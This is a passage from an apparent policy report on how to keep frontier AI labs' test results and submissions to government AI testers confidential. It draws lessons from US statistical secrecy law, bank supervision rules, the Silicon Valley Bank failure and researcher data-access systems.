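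CIPSEA also allows some sharing, on much tighter terms than the Federal Reports Act. Only the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics may exchange identifiable business data under this provision. They need a written agreement that states which data they will share, for what statistical purpose, who may examine the data and how the recipient will keep them secure. Whether an agency could demand the same information itself no longer matters. The tax code, an older secrecy law, has restricted even this limited sharing, because much of the Census Bureau's business data comes from tax records, which the code does not let the Bureau of Labor Statistics see.

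Anderson and Seltzer doubt that CIPSEA would withstand a sustained attack made in the name of an important public purpose. They find that the executive branch and the courts were often indifferent or hostile to statistical secrecy, while Congress usually defended it once a dispute became public. The OMB officials who must resist a powerful attorney general in private are fairly low-ranking.

### When a transfer counts as lawful

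Information not covered by a statistical confidentiality pledge, including the models and test results that labs now show CAISI, is far less protected from sharing between agencies. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which replaced the Federal Reports Act, lets agencies share what they collect on standard forms unless sharing would be "inconsistent with any applicable law", a condition that restricts sharing less than its wording suggests.

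The Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI, held companies' applications for export licenses under a statute that barred their public disclosure. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) concluded that law enforcement and intelligence agencies could still have the applications, because a law that forbids an agency to tell the public does not forbid it to tell another agency.

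The Paperwork Reduction Act applies only when an agency asks ten or more respondents identical questions. There may be fewer than ten frontier labs, but OMB presumes that a questionnaire sent to most of an industry meets the threshold. A test of a single model probably doesn't meet it. Other agencies might still get the test results, because the lawyers had a second argument that covered information outside the act. The secretary could publish confidential export data if the national interest required it, so they inferred that he could also take the lesser step of sharing it within the government. The president could direct him to do so.

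The Trade Secrets Act does not reliably prevent agencies from sharing information either. In 1999 the agency that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to share their proprietary information with other financial regulators. It consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch generally follows. In the office's reply, *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information*, Treanor (1999) concluded that the sharing would be "authorized by law", as the Act requires, because the agency's statute implicitly allowed it. He assumed that the recipients would keep the information confidential.

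Treanor did not need to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covers transfers between agencies, but he cited several judges who doubted it. He also cited an earlier opinion from his office, which relied on the president's constitutional powers to conclude that agencies may presumably exchange commercial information for legitimate purposes unless Congress has explicitly forbidden it. Courts need not accept that view, but a lab will often not know about a transfer in time to challenge it in court.

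Whether an agency may share confidential information with another agency can therefore depend on a few words in a statute. In 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel found that the auto safety law barred regulators from giving manufacturers' trade secrets to the FTC, according to a later Justice Department opinion (1980). The office's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) reached the opposite result because that act prohibited disclosure only to the public.

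### The 2025 order against information silos

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos". It told agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records so they could find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads also had to rescind or modify guidance that hindered sharing between agencies. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so the statutes that protect particular records became more important.

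The first disputes concerned data about people rather than firms. The Agriculture Department cited the order when it demanded that states hand over personal data on food stamp applicants. A group of states sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in California blocked the demand for those states while the case continued. The food stamp law limits who may see applicants' details and for what purpose, and the judge thought the department's plans probably exceeded those limits.

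A related case involved a weaker promise. For years the government had said it would not use the records of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, for immigration enforcement. In 2025 health officials gave enrollees' data to the immigration authorities, and several states sued. In August another federal judge in California stopped the transfers for those states, largely because the government had not properly explained its policy change. In December, after the government gave its reasons, he let it share basic details such as addresses, which he found the law clearly allowed.

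Both were early rulings, and neither involved trade secrets. But they suggest that a limit in a statute is more likely to stop a transfer than a promise made only as a matter of policy, which may just delay it for a few months. A lab's memorandum of understanding with CAISI falls between the two, because it is a signed agreement and the lab can respond to a breach by refusing further tests. The lab would lose that option if Congress made testing compulsory.

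### The case against secrecy inside the government

The statisticians' strongest opponent in 1962 was Representative Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee and co-author of the 1950 law against anticompetitive mergers. He thought Congress should open the original census returns to antitrust enforcers rather than protect the copies. He told the committee that different departments of one government should not be playing "blind man's buff" with evidence of lawbreaking. Merger cases depend heavily on each company's market share, and census returns were often the only reliable source for that figure.

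Celler cited a case in which the Census Bureau had refused to give a company under investigation copies of its own past reports, which the company apparently wanted in order to satisfy the FTC. The FTC then had to send an attorney and an accountant to Chicago to reconstruct the figures from less detailed plant records. This cost several thousand dollars and threatened to undermine the case. The secrecy rule had protected nobody, since the company wanted the reports released. Scammon called the refusal exceptional and said the bureau had resumed giving companies copies of their own reports.

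Celler also doubted that firms would lie if investigators could read their answers. False census answers were already a crime, and people filed tax returns without any such promise of secrecy. Scammon had told the committee that most of the reports at issue were voluntary and that the bureau had no agents to enforce the rest. Celler said nearly all were compulsory. But a legal duty to answer does little for accuracy unless the government can check the answer.

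That is a reason to keep a lab's account of its near misses secret, but a weaker reason to keep the results of CAISI's own tests secret, since those depend less on the lab's candor. Secrecy may persuade a lab to lend its model, but it does not make the results more accurate. If a test shows that a model can break into the control systems of power stations, the officials who defend the power grid need to know. Keeping the result from them would be the kind of self-inflicted ignorance that Celler complained about.

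His argument is less convincing when applied to prosecutors, because a ban on sharing does not give a lab immunity. Prosecutors can still demand the underlying facts from the lab, but the lab then knows it is under investigation and can object in court, which can be slow. The FTC first asked St. Regis for information in September 1956 and was still in court over it five years later. Labs could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. A law that protects a lab's reports from transfer should also require the lab to preserve its original logs and test records, and should set real penalties for delay once a court has upheld a demand.

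### What to write into an AI statute

A statute should protect the lab's copies of what it sends the agency as strongly as the agency's own file. The 1962 wording is a good start, but it should also cover attachments, later corrections, replacement copies and anything the agency sends back, such as a draft evaluation. Ordinary business records should stay open to subpoena, because otherwise a lab could hide an embarrassing internal test by attaching it to a submission. The statute should also say that it binds state courts, where many injured users would sue.

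The statute should forbid disclosure to other agencies as well as to the public, and list the exceptions. Each exception should name the recipient, the type of information and the permitted use. For instance, the officials who protect the power grid might receive test results about attacks on it, but not the lab's incident reports or training costs. The recipient should accept the same duties and penalties as the agency that collected the information, as the Federal Reports Act required, and should have no right to pass the information on.

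The list should have a separate entry for Congress. The export law in the 1981 opinion gave any committee with jurisdiction access to confidential information on request. The committee could publish the information only if the full committee decided that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. A similar rule would let legislators supervise CAISI without letting individual members release a lab's test results on their own.

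**Other laws.** General sharing powers will override a secrecy clause that does not mention them. Following CIPSEA's treatment of the energy statutes, an AI statute should override the Paperwork Reduction Act by name and state that no executive order or implied power authorizes a transfer. It should not give the secretary broad discretion to publish in the national interest, because government lawyers have read such discretion as a power to share. For urgent releases, the statute should specify what officials may release and to whom.

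**Emergencies.** No statute can stop a later Congress from passing another section 1402, but a statute can make a careless suspension less likely. It could provide that a later law suspends the protection only if that law names it, and only for information that labs submit afterward. A later Congress could override this rule too, but judges would have a reason to look for clear wording before concluding that it had. The statute could also require that any suspension end on a fixed date, and that agencies state the purpose of each request and record the request in a register that an inspector general checks. The 1942 rules required agencies to report their statistical requests, but nobody enforced them.

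The agency can also limit what an emergency law could reach by deleting material it no longer needs. In the 1920s a congressional committee threatened to subpoena individual carmakers' figures from Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, who is said to have answered that he would burn them first. An official who burned records under such a threat today could go to prison, so the agency should agree on a deletion schedule with each lab before it receives anything, and follow it before anyone asks for the files.

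## Letting a supervisor act on secrets without publishing them

A government that wants to stop a danger, rather than only measure it, needs officials who can read a firm's files and then give the firm orders. Such officials have supervised American banks since the 1860s, and in return they keep their findings secret.

### One examination, step by step

Three federal agencies do most of the examining. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the other banks. Examiners may work on the premises of a large bank all year, according to *Satisfying the Banking Regulators' "Right to Know" While Maintaining Confidentiality* (Lambrakopoulos, Baker and Flinn, 2017).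 These resident examiners meet the bank's risk managers and read the reports that go to its board, so they often learn of problems before requesting any documents.

Suppose supervisors suspect that a bank is underestimating how much it would lose if interest rates rose. Their agency opens an examination of that subject and sends the bank a request letter, which might ask for its forecasting model, the internal auditors' reports on the model and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. The bank has little legal basis to refuse, because federal law lets national bank examiners look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath.

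The examiners test the model, interview the people who run it and discuss their conclusions with management before writing to the bank. They record each serious criticism as a "matter requiring attention", which describes the weakness and what the bank must do about it. Usually once a year, the agency also sends the board a report of examination that summarizes the findings. The report grades the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on subjects such as its management and its access to cash, and outsiders don't learn the grades.

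If the bank is slow to fix the problem, the agency can ask the bank's board to sign a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement that lists the required fixes. The next step is a formal order, which can restrict the bank's business. The agency can also fine the bank or remove its executives. Congress requires the agencies to publish final orders, but a draft stays secret until both sides have signed it. The bank and its examiners may have been arguing for years before the public sees an order.

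Bank examiners now have less freedom to criticize. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that point examiners toward material financial risks and limit how they revisit past conduct (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Outsiders can hardly judge who is right, because they cannot read the criticisms that the new standards would rule out.

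### Whose secret it is

The agencies call the information that supervision produces confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Fed's definition, in the eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers whatever the Fed creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or punishing a firm, if FOIA Exemption 8 applies to it. It also covers anything derived from that information, wherever it is. If a bank's treasurer summarizes an examiner's complaint in an email to a colleague, that part of the email is CSI too.

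The OCC's current rule, in part 4 of the same title of federal regulations, uses the broader term "non-public OCC information" and declares it the agency's property. The other regulators take the same view of their examination reports, according to a 2020 comparison by the law firm Gibson Dunn. A bank therefore cannot publish its own grade, even a good one. It may discuss the findings with its directors and staff, but its freedom to go further depends on which agency supervises it:

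| May the bank show CSI to... | Federal Reserve | OCC | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| its parent company? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is the majority shareholder and the bank's board approves |
| other companies in its group? | Yes | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| outside lawyers? | Yes | Yes | Only with consent |
| outside auditors? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| consultants? | Yes, under a written agreement | Yes, under a written agreement | Only with consent |

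Even when a bank may share the Fed's findings, the disclosure generally has to serve a business purpose or an adviser's work for the bank. The bank also needs the Fed's consent to show the findings to another regulator.

The supervisor has much more freedom than the bank to disclose confidential information. Under the Fed's rule, the Board may disclose non-public information "whenever it is necessary or appropriate" for exercising any of its powers, and the Board decides when that is the case. A bank that thinks the Fed has published a misleading account cannot publish the rest of the correspondence in response unless the Fed agrees.

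### Keeping the exchange out of lawsuits

When shareholders or customers sue a bank, they often want to know what its examiners thought. The bank examination privilege lets the supervisor refuse to tell them. Judges developed it to keep banks and supervisors candid with each other. Lambrakopoulos and colleagues quote a 1992 appeals court decision in which the court reasoned that because bank supervision is informal and more or less continuous, communication between the bank and its supervisor must be too.

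The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it, even if the bank wants the judge to see a favorable report. A bank that receives a demand for its examination report must give the agency a chance to object.

Facts get much less protection than opinions. In a lawsuit over interest-rate losses, the supervisor could withhold an examiner's view that the bank's forecasts were careless. It could not use the privilege to hide how many long-term bonds the bank held. Even opinions are not safe if the person asking shows good cause. Judges usually weigh five things:

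1. How relevant the evidence is.
2. Whether other evidence is available.
3. How serious the lawsuit is.
4. What role the government has in the lawsuit.
5. Whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future.

An investor who can prove the same point from the bank's own files is therefore worse placed than one who has no other evidence.

CAISI has no established equivalent of the bank examination privilege. Any federal agency may resist disclosing the internal deliberations that led to a decision, but that privilege also covers communications between the agency and the bank. A judge might extend the same reasoning to AI testing, but courts seldom create new privileges, so a lab should assume that its correspondence with CAISI could be disclosed in a lawsuit unless some other protection applies.

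### Showing a supervisor the lawyers' report

After an accident, a firm often asks its lawyers to find out what happened. Their report is usually privileged, which means the firm's opponents in court cannot see it. It may also be the best available account of the accident, so a supervisor will want it.

For most firms, handing privileged documents to the government is dangerous. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of documents from his office. He gave prosecutors the documents after they promised in writing not to share them with outsiders unless the law or a court required it. The heirs' opponent, DC Comics, then asked for the same documents. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the lawyer had given up the privilege against everyone, despite the promise. Most other courts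 that have considered such "selective waiver", in which a firm shows a privileged document to the government but keeps it from others, have also rejected it, because the privilege exists to help people speak freely to their lawyers, not to help them cooperate with officials.

Congress made banks an exception in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), giving information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision "shall not be construed as waiving, destroying, or otherwise affecting any privilege" against anyone other than that supervisor. The section covers federal, state and foreign bank supervisors. It does not stop the supervisor from using the information against the bank, and it does not protect a bank that gives the same information to the Justice Department.

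Banks needed the exception more than most firms because they can hardly refuse to cooperate. The Fed maintains that its examination power overrides a bank's privilege, and a bank that withholds a report may provoke a wider inquiry. Lambrakopoulos and colleagues suggest that a bank with especially sensitive material offer a factual presentation or summary, or let examiners inspect the document without taking a copy.

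CAISI is not a bank supervisor, so a lab that gave it a lawyers' report on a loss of control would risk waiving privilege, as the lawyer did in *Pacific Pictures*. A confidentiality clause in the lab's memorandum of understanding might not help, since the prosecutors' written promise did not help in that case. Until Congress acts, the lab can safely do little more than give CAISI the underlying facts and logs, which were never privileged, and keep the lawyers' conclusions to itself. Officials would then have to repeat much of the analysis.

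### The OCC's case against its own rules

The most detailed recent criticism of bank secrecy comes from one of the agencies that enforce it. In an August proposal, OCC (2026) argued that its present rules put too much weight on confidentiality. It said the rules slow mergers, because a buyer cannot see the examiners' criticisms of the bank it wants to buy. They also keep a bank from showing findings to sister companies that may be able to help fix the problems, and prevent the public from judging the OCC. The agency thinks its broad definitions and a reference to criminal penalties, which it would remove, have discouraged banks even from asking for permission to share information.

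The OCC would let a bank show CSI to six kinds of recipient without asking first, if the disclosure is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision:

1. **Affiliates**, meaning companies under common control with the bank, and their staff. The OCC would add no further conditions because it believes their interests match the bank's.
2. **Service providers**, such as consultants and technology firms, if they are incorporated in the United States, need the information for their work and sign a confidentiality agreement. The bank must log the kinds of information it shares.
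3. **Candidates for senior executive posts**, one at a time for each post, with the board's approval and a confidentiality agreement.
4. **Possible merger partners**, up to three for each deal, if they are negotiating in good faith. They must use the findings only to assess the deal, and must give up any claim against the OCC if the findings prove wrong.
5. **A merger partner's lawyers and consultants**, if they are based in the United States.
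6. **Non-profit organizations**, including trade associations and universities, which may combine anonymized findings from many banks for research or to argue for changes in supervision.

The confidentiality agreements would let the OCC sue a recipient directly, and the restrictions would also bind anyone who later received the information. The OCC could also order a recipient who misused the information to return or destroy it.

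Other federal agencies would also get easier access. A bank could answer their demands after giving the OCC 30 days to object, or 15 if the request came from the Fed or the FDIC. Agencies other than those two would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The OCC itself could give CSI to any federal, state, tribal or foreign agency unless a law prohibited it. A frontier lab should want a much stricter rule, with a closed list of recipients.

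Under the proposal, the same document can be secret in one place and not in another. For example, if a bank writes a business plan for its own purposes, the copy on its own computers is not confidential supervisory information (CSI), and the bank may show it to anyone. If an examiner asks for the plan, the copy in the OCC's files is CSI. A memo that the bank writes to answer the examiner's questions is CSI in both places, as is any summary of the examiner's views. The Fed already makes the same distinction.

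This approach would work well for frontier labs. A safety test that a lab ran to decide whether to release a model would remain an ordinary business record, which the lab could publish and a court could demand. CAISI's copy of the test and the lab's written answers to CAISI's questions would be confidential. The lab could therefore give officials the test without exposing all its correspondence with them, but it could not keep an embarrassing test secret by submitting it.

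The FDIC made a similar proposal in June 2026, with some differences. For instance, it would cover majority shareholders and would let a bank show findings to a candidate for a senior post only after offering them the job, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, 2026. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December, so the older restrictions still apply.

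Even if the OCC finishes the rule, judges will decide whether a bank's permitted disclosures waive the examination privilege. The more people see a finding, the easier it is for a litigant to argue that the OCC no longer treats it as secret. The OCC writes that only it can waive the privilege, and that these disclosures will not do so because the recipients share an interest in good supervision. Judges need not accept this view, and the shared interest is more plausible for a bank's auditor than for a rival considering buying the bank.

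### When a secret is too old to keep

The OCC also proposes a time limit on confidentiality. If someone requests a record that is at least 25 years old, the agency would release it unless an exemption applied and there was good cause to withhold it, such as personal details in the file. Exemption 8 covers nearly everything in an examination file, so release would usually depend on whether there was good cause to withhold the record. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left and the criticisms no longer describe the bank, and that examiners today will not hold back because a record might be released that much later. The agency has asked whether 25 years is the right period, and whether it should publish grades or matters requiring attention once they reach a certain age.

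The EU's Court of Justice set a much shorter period in its 2018 *Baumeister* ruling. Ewald Baumeister had lost money with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that collapsed in 2005 after running a pyramid scheme. He asked BaFin, the German financial supervisor, for its files on the firm, and BaFin refused. The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and its release would be likely to harm the firm that supplied it, somebody else or the system of supervision.

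The Court added that business secrets normally lose their protection once they are five years old. A firm can still protect an older secret by showing that it remains essential to the firm's own commercial position or another firm's. The presumption does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods.

The OCC's 25 years would cover the whole file, while the Court's five cover only commercial secrets, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. The Court also makes the firm justify a longer period, whereas under the OCC's proposal the agency would have to find good cause. The Court's approach suits AI better because the length of protection depends on why each piece of information is secret. A test score loses most of its value to rivals once the model is on sale, so 25 years would be far too long and even five is generous. A training technique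 might still be valuable after five years, and the lab could try to prove that. Working instructions for an attack could stay secret indefinitely, because the danger they pose doesn't depend on the lab's market position.

### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

The best-known recent test of these rules came after Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, failed on March 10, 2023, following a run by its depositors. Seven weeks later, the Fed published its examiners' confidential letters to the bank, along with a review of its own work. The Fed explained on the page that holds the letters that it had decided "the substantial public interest outweighs the need to maintain the information's confidentiality".

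Blockworks, a financial news site, reported from the review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, compared with about 10 at other banks. Examiners had planned to lower its grade for interest-rate risk, which contributed to its failure, but the bank failed before they did. In announcing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) conceded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about the ones they found.

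Defenders of secrecy can fairly argue that a public warning might have started the run sooner, since most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. But an earlier run might have been less destructive. In late 2021, when examiners criticized the bank's planning for a cash shortage, interest rates were still close to zero and its bonds had lost little value. It could probably have sold them then and paid its depositors, which it could no longer do by March 2023.

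Secrecy also did not prevent the run. Depositors fled after the bank itself announced a loss on its bonds and a plan to raise capital, and its public accounts had already shown much larger losses on bonds it had not sold. Outsiders could not see the growing number of unresolved findings, so neither Congress nor the bank's investors could ask the Fed why it was moving so slowly.

Since then, people with opposing views of supervision have used the papers the Fed released to support their arguments. Michael Barr, who led the review, concluded that the Fed had lacked force and urgency. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that tougher supervision alone would not fix it. In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, a Fed governor cited the bank's dozens of unresolved supervisory findings as proof that more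 findings do not mean better supervision.

The Fed has also hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the failures again because its own staff did the first review in a hurry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released a letter asking the Fed's inspector general whether the new review was a waste of money. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in September that its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors, according to Campbell (2026), *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*. Nobody outside the Fed could have had this argument without the documents.

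The release also tests the claim that banks and examiners will stop being frank if they expect publication. Officials often rely on this claim. The OCC accepts it even while proposing to loosen the rules, but bases it on supervisory experience rather than measurement. Nobody seems to have shown that other banks told the Fed less after April 2023. The test is weak, because banks may have seen the release as a rare exception for a bank that no longer existed. Bartlett Naylor, a financial policy advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen, told Fortune (2023) that the Fed's admission of fault had added to its credibility.

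Banks have other reasons to doubt that what they tell supervisors stays secret. Hackers have broken into the OCC's email, and in July 2026 the regulators said they would restrict how they send and store the most sensitive material (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). If banks keep talking to examiners anyway, their legal duty to answer may matter more than their confidence that the information will stay secret.

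### Which reasons hold for an AI lab

The fear of a run justifies some secrecy in bank supervision, but it does not apply to AI labs. A sound bank can fail within a day if its depositors all want their money at once, and the panic can spread to banks that did nothing wrong. A lab's customers can leave after a bad safety report, but they will mostly go to other labs, and they may have good reason to leave. Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a way around a model's safeguards that the lab has not yet repaired. That is a reason to delay publication until the repair, with a set date after which the supervisor must explain any further delay.

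**The need for candor** applies in part to AI supervision. If Congress gave an AI supervisor the powers of a bank examiner, labs would have to hand over documents whether or not they trusted it. But trust would still affect how much engineers volunteered about undocumented worries and how bluntly examiners wrote. The bank examination privilege protects roughly the right material, since it covers opinions and exchanges more than facts. Candor is a stronger argument for confidentiality today, because labs lend their models to CAISI by agreement and can stop.

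Labs fear copying much more than banks do. A rival bank might learn from an examination report which loans had gone bad, but it would seldom learn how to build a better product. A report on a frontier lab could describe a training method that a competitor might adopt within weeks.

For this reason, a lawmaker should not copy the OCC's six exceptions. A bank's technology contractor is rarely its main competitor, but some cloud companies that rent computers to frontier labs also train their own frontier models. The merger exception would be worse, because it could let three rivals see a lab's secrets when at most one of them would buy the lab. An AI rule could let such contractors see the safety findings they need to fix a problem, while keeping the description of the lab's methods in a separate annex that stays with the supervisor.

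Frontier labs should also have more freedom than banks to talk about findings on their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the improvements they made after government testers found security flaws. If CAISI had owned those findings the way the OCC owns an examination report, the companies would have needed its permission to warn their customers. A lab could instead notify the supervisor and publish unless the supervisor objected within 15 days, the period the OCC proposes for disclosures to the Fed. To stop labs from advertising only the flattering parts, the supervisor should be free to publish its remaining conclusions on the same subject.

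Congress would have to write the protection for lawyers' reports, and it could copy 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) almost word for word, adding the AI supervisor to the list of agencies. The supervisor should remain free to act on what it reads. Otherwise, a lab could stop the government from acting on a dangerous fact by putting it in a lawyer's report.

The remaining danger is that the supervisor will use secrecy to hide its own mistakes, as bank supervisors could for years at Silicon Valley Bank. An official who approved a model that later caused a disaster would have a strong motive to keep the file secret. Bank law partly addresses this by requiring the inspector general to report after a costly failure. An AI statute could require the same after any serious accident with a model the agency had examined, though such reports come only after the damage.

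An AI supervisor could publish how many overdue findings each named lab has and how late they are, without describing the weaknesses. It could do this at an earlier stage than a bank supervisor, who would be very reluctant to publish such a list at all. A list showing 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 might have caused a run on the bank. The same list for a frontier lab would embarrass the lab and prompt questions for the supervisor, and the lab could shorten it by fixing the weaknesses.

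## Choosing who may see what, and where

A rule against misuse does not limit how many copies of a secret exist, and any copy can be stolen. So statistical agencies and bank supervisors also control who may read sensitive records, and where. Statisticians have run secure reading rooms for decades, but American bank supervisors agreed on a common approach to their most sensitive documents only in July 2026.

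### Three grades of statistical access

Anyone can read a statistical agency's published tables, so before releasing a table the agency removes or alters any figure that would expose a respondent. Over the years, the Census Bureau has left cells blank, swapped records and added small random amounts to its figures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

Agencies also release public-use files so that researchers can run their own calculations. These files contain individual records with names removed and revealing details blurred. They mostly describe people and households, because a reader could recognize a large company from its industry and size alone.

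The Bureau keeps the original records, known as restricted microdata, on its own servers. Outside researchers can work with them in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure room that the Bureau runs with a partner such as a university or a Federal Reserve Bank. The law lets only sworn staff examine individual returns, so the researcher first takes an oath and receives "special sworn status", which makes them legally a temporary member of staff. Congress created this status for people who help the Bureau do its own work, so nobody has a right to it. Each grant covers one approved project and the data that project needs.

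### One project from application to result

Suppose an economist wants to know whether companies that spend more on research survive longer. She first sends a two- or three-page outline to the administrator of the nearest Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC), who helps her revise it. Her full application must explain why public data would not answer her question and how the work would benefit the U.S. Census Bureau. The Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) prohibit projects with a regulatory or commercial purpose, and also prohibit specific policy recommendations.

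At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check its legality and the risk that its results would identify someone. An agency normally has 12 weeks to decide, or 24 if it must decide jointly with other agencies. There is no limit if a body outside the federal statistical system, such as a state government, must also approve, according to the *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which hosts the shared application website. Time an applicant spends answering reviewers' comments does not count toward the limits.

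In 2025, reviews of applications for confidential federal statistical data took an average of 53 days when the application went to one agency and 129 days when it went to several, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the NSF's statistical office. Applications that needed outside approval have averaged 196 days since the system opened in December 2022. But four agencies paused reviews or otherwise restricted applications during 2025, and in June 2026 the National Center for Education Statistics was still not accepting applications.

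Once the Bureau approves the project, the economist applies for sworn status. She gives her fingerprints, lists her past homes, jobs and foreign travel, and sits for an interview. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* advises applicants to allow at least three to four months. Foreign nationals may apply, but every applicant must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Her oath lasts for life, and breaking it carries the same penalties that the Bureau's staff face.

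A researcher using U.S. Census Bureau data in a research data center works at a computer that has no hard drive and displays data stored on the Bureau's servers. The computer has no internet connection, and she may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick. If she wants to use her own data or programs, Bureau staff must load them for her. She may not browse records that her project does not need. Under the Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026), she also may not take handwritten notes out of the center or discuss unreleased results with her co-author over lunch. Some experienced researchers may log in from elsewhere, unless their data includes tax records, as much business data does.

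When she has a result, she submits it with a memo and supporting statistics. A center administrator and a disclosure avoidance officer, whose job is to spot figures that would identify someone, review it. They check that each figure covers enough firms and that no firm dominates it. They also compare the result with everything the project has already released, because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. If one table covered 12 factories with 900 workers and another covered 11 of them with 700, any reader could work out that the missing factory employed 200.

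The review usually takes about six weeks, and the Bureau then emails her the approved file. If she needs something sooner for a conference, she can ask to release only whether each effect was positive or negative and whether it was statistically significant. The review is faster because this reveals much less.

If the review of her proposal had taken the full 12 weeks and the background check four months, she would have waited nearly seven months before seeing any data. Frontier labs can replace a model in that time. An AI agency could shorten the wait by clearing a standing group of experts in advance and reviewing only the choice of expert and task when a new model arrives.

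An AI agency would also need to adapt the Bureau's rules on affiliation. Applicants must belong to a university, a government research office or a non-profit organization, which excludes a competitor's employees but not a professor who consults for a competitor or owns its shares. Many of the people who could judge a frontier lab's work have such ties, so the agency should ask about them before it offers anyone the oath.

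### How the EU shares business records

The European Union also lets researchers see confidential business records, but it relies more on their institutions. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013* (2013), a university or research institute must first be recognised by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The institution must show that it does independent research and can keep data secure, and a senior representative signs a confidentiality undertaking that covers all its researchers. Recognition takes about four weeks, and Eurostat then takes another eight to ten weeks to consider a research proposal.

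Researchers can ask for two versions of the data. A "secure-use file" omits only names. Researchers may read it only in Eurostat's Safe Centre in Luxembourg or at another accredited facility, and somebody must check their results before release. A "scientific-use file" has blurred details, and Eurostat sends it to the researcher, who must destroy it and anything confidential derived from it at the end of the project.

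Eurostat's survey of innovation in companies exists in both versions:

| Information about each company | Scientific-use file | Secure-use file |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Broad group | Narrow industry |
| Number of employees | One of four size classes | Exact number |
| Location of head office | Home country, elsewhere in or near the EU, or the rest of the world | Country |
| Turnover | Altered figure | Exact figure |
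| Spending on innovation | Share of turnover | Amount |

Eurostat alters the turnover figures by microaggregation, which replaces the values of several similar companies with their average. Three companies with turnovers of €40 million, €44 million and €48 million would all appear with €44 million. The total stays the same, but nobody can look up one company's actual turnover.

Access to the intact version has widened slowly. An institution can now set up its own access point if it has a separate room with a lock and Eurostat accredits it. According to Eurostat's *How to apply for microdata access?* (2024), this option covered only the innovation survey and an earnings survey.

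The EU also gives a say to the national statistical offices, which collect the answers and send them to Eurostat. A project can use an office's data only if that office approves. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute could adopt the same rule for anything they exchange. The institute that first received a lab's file would then have to agree before the other used it for something new.

### The July 2026 statement on bank documents

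Bank examiners used to take copies of sensitive documents as a matter of routine. In their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed on July 16, 2026 to collect and store less of what they call highly sensitive information. They gave four examples:

- diagrams of a bank's computer network
- detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the bank's systems
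- technical details of specific weaknesses in its security
- plans for replacing its senior managers

The bank's management has to flag highly sensitive information. At the start of an examination, examiners tell the bank that it may do so, and the two sides then discuss whether the material qualifies and how to protect it. The examiners may read it at the bank's offices or on the bank's computer systems, or accept a redacted or summarized copy. They may also restrict how they send a document and who can open it. A bank that disagrees with their decision can complain to its main federal regulator, and the examiners must explain in advance how to do so. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) applies this approach to small community banks too.

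Examiners can still take a copy if, after reading the material by one of the other methods, they decide they need it for the supervisory record and their superiors approve. A redacted version or a summary may be enough if it meets the legal requirements.

The agencies promised only to consider the alternatives, and they stated that the document gives banks no right that a court could enforce. That also applies to their promise to tell banks within 72 hours of a breach, which Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, described as part of a memo nobody can enforce. A bank whose examiners insist on a copy can complain to their superiors but has little other recourse. The banks' trade groups have described the change more generously than the agencies did. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed it as making clear that banks can keep control of highly sensitive data within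 their own systems.

### What it costs to leave the records in place

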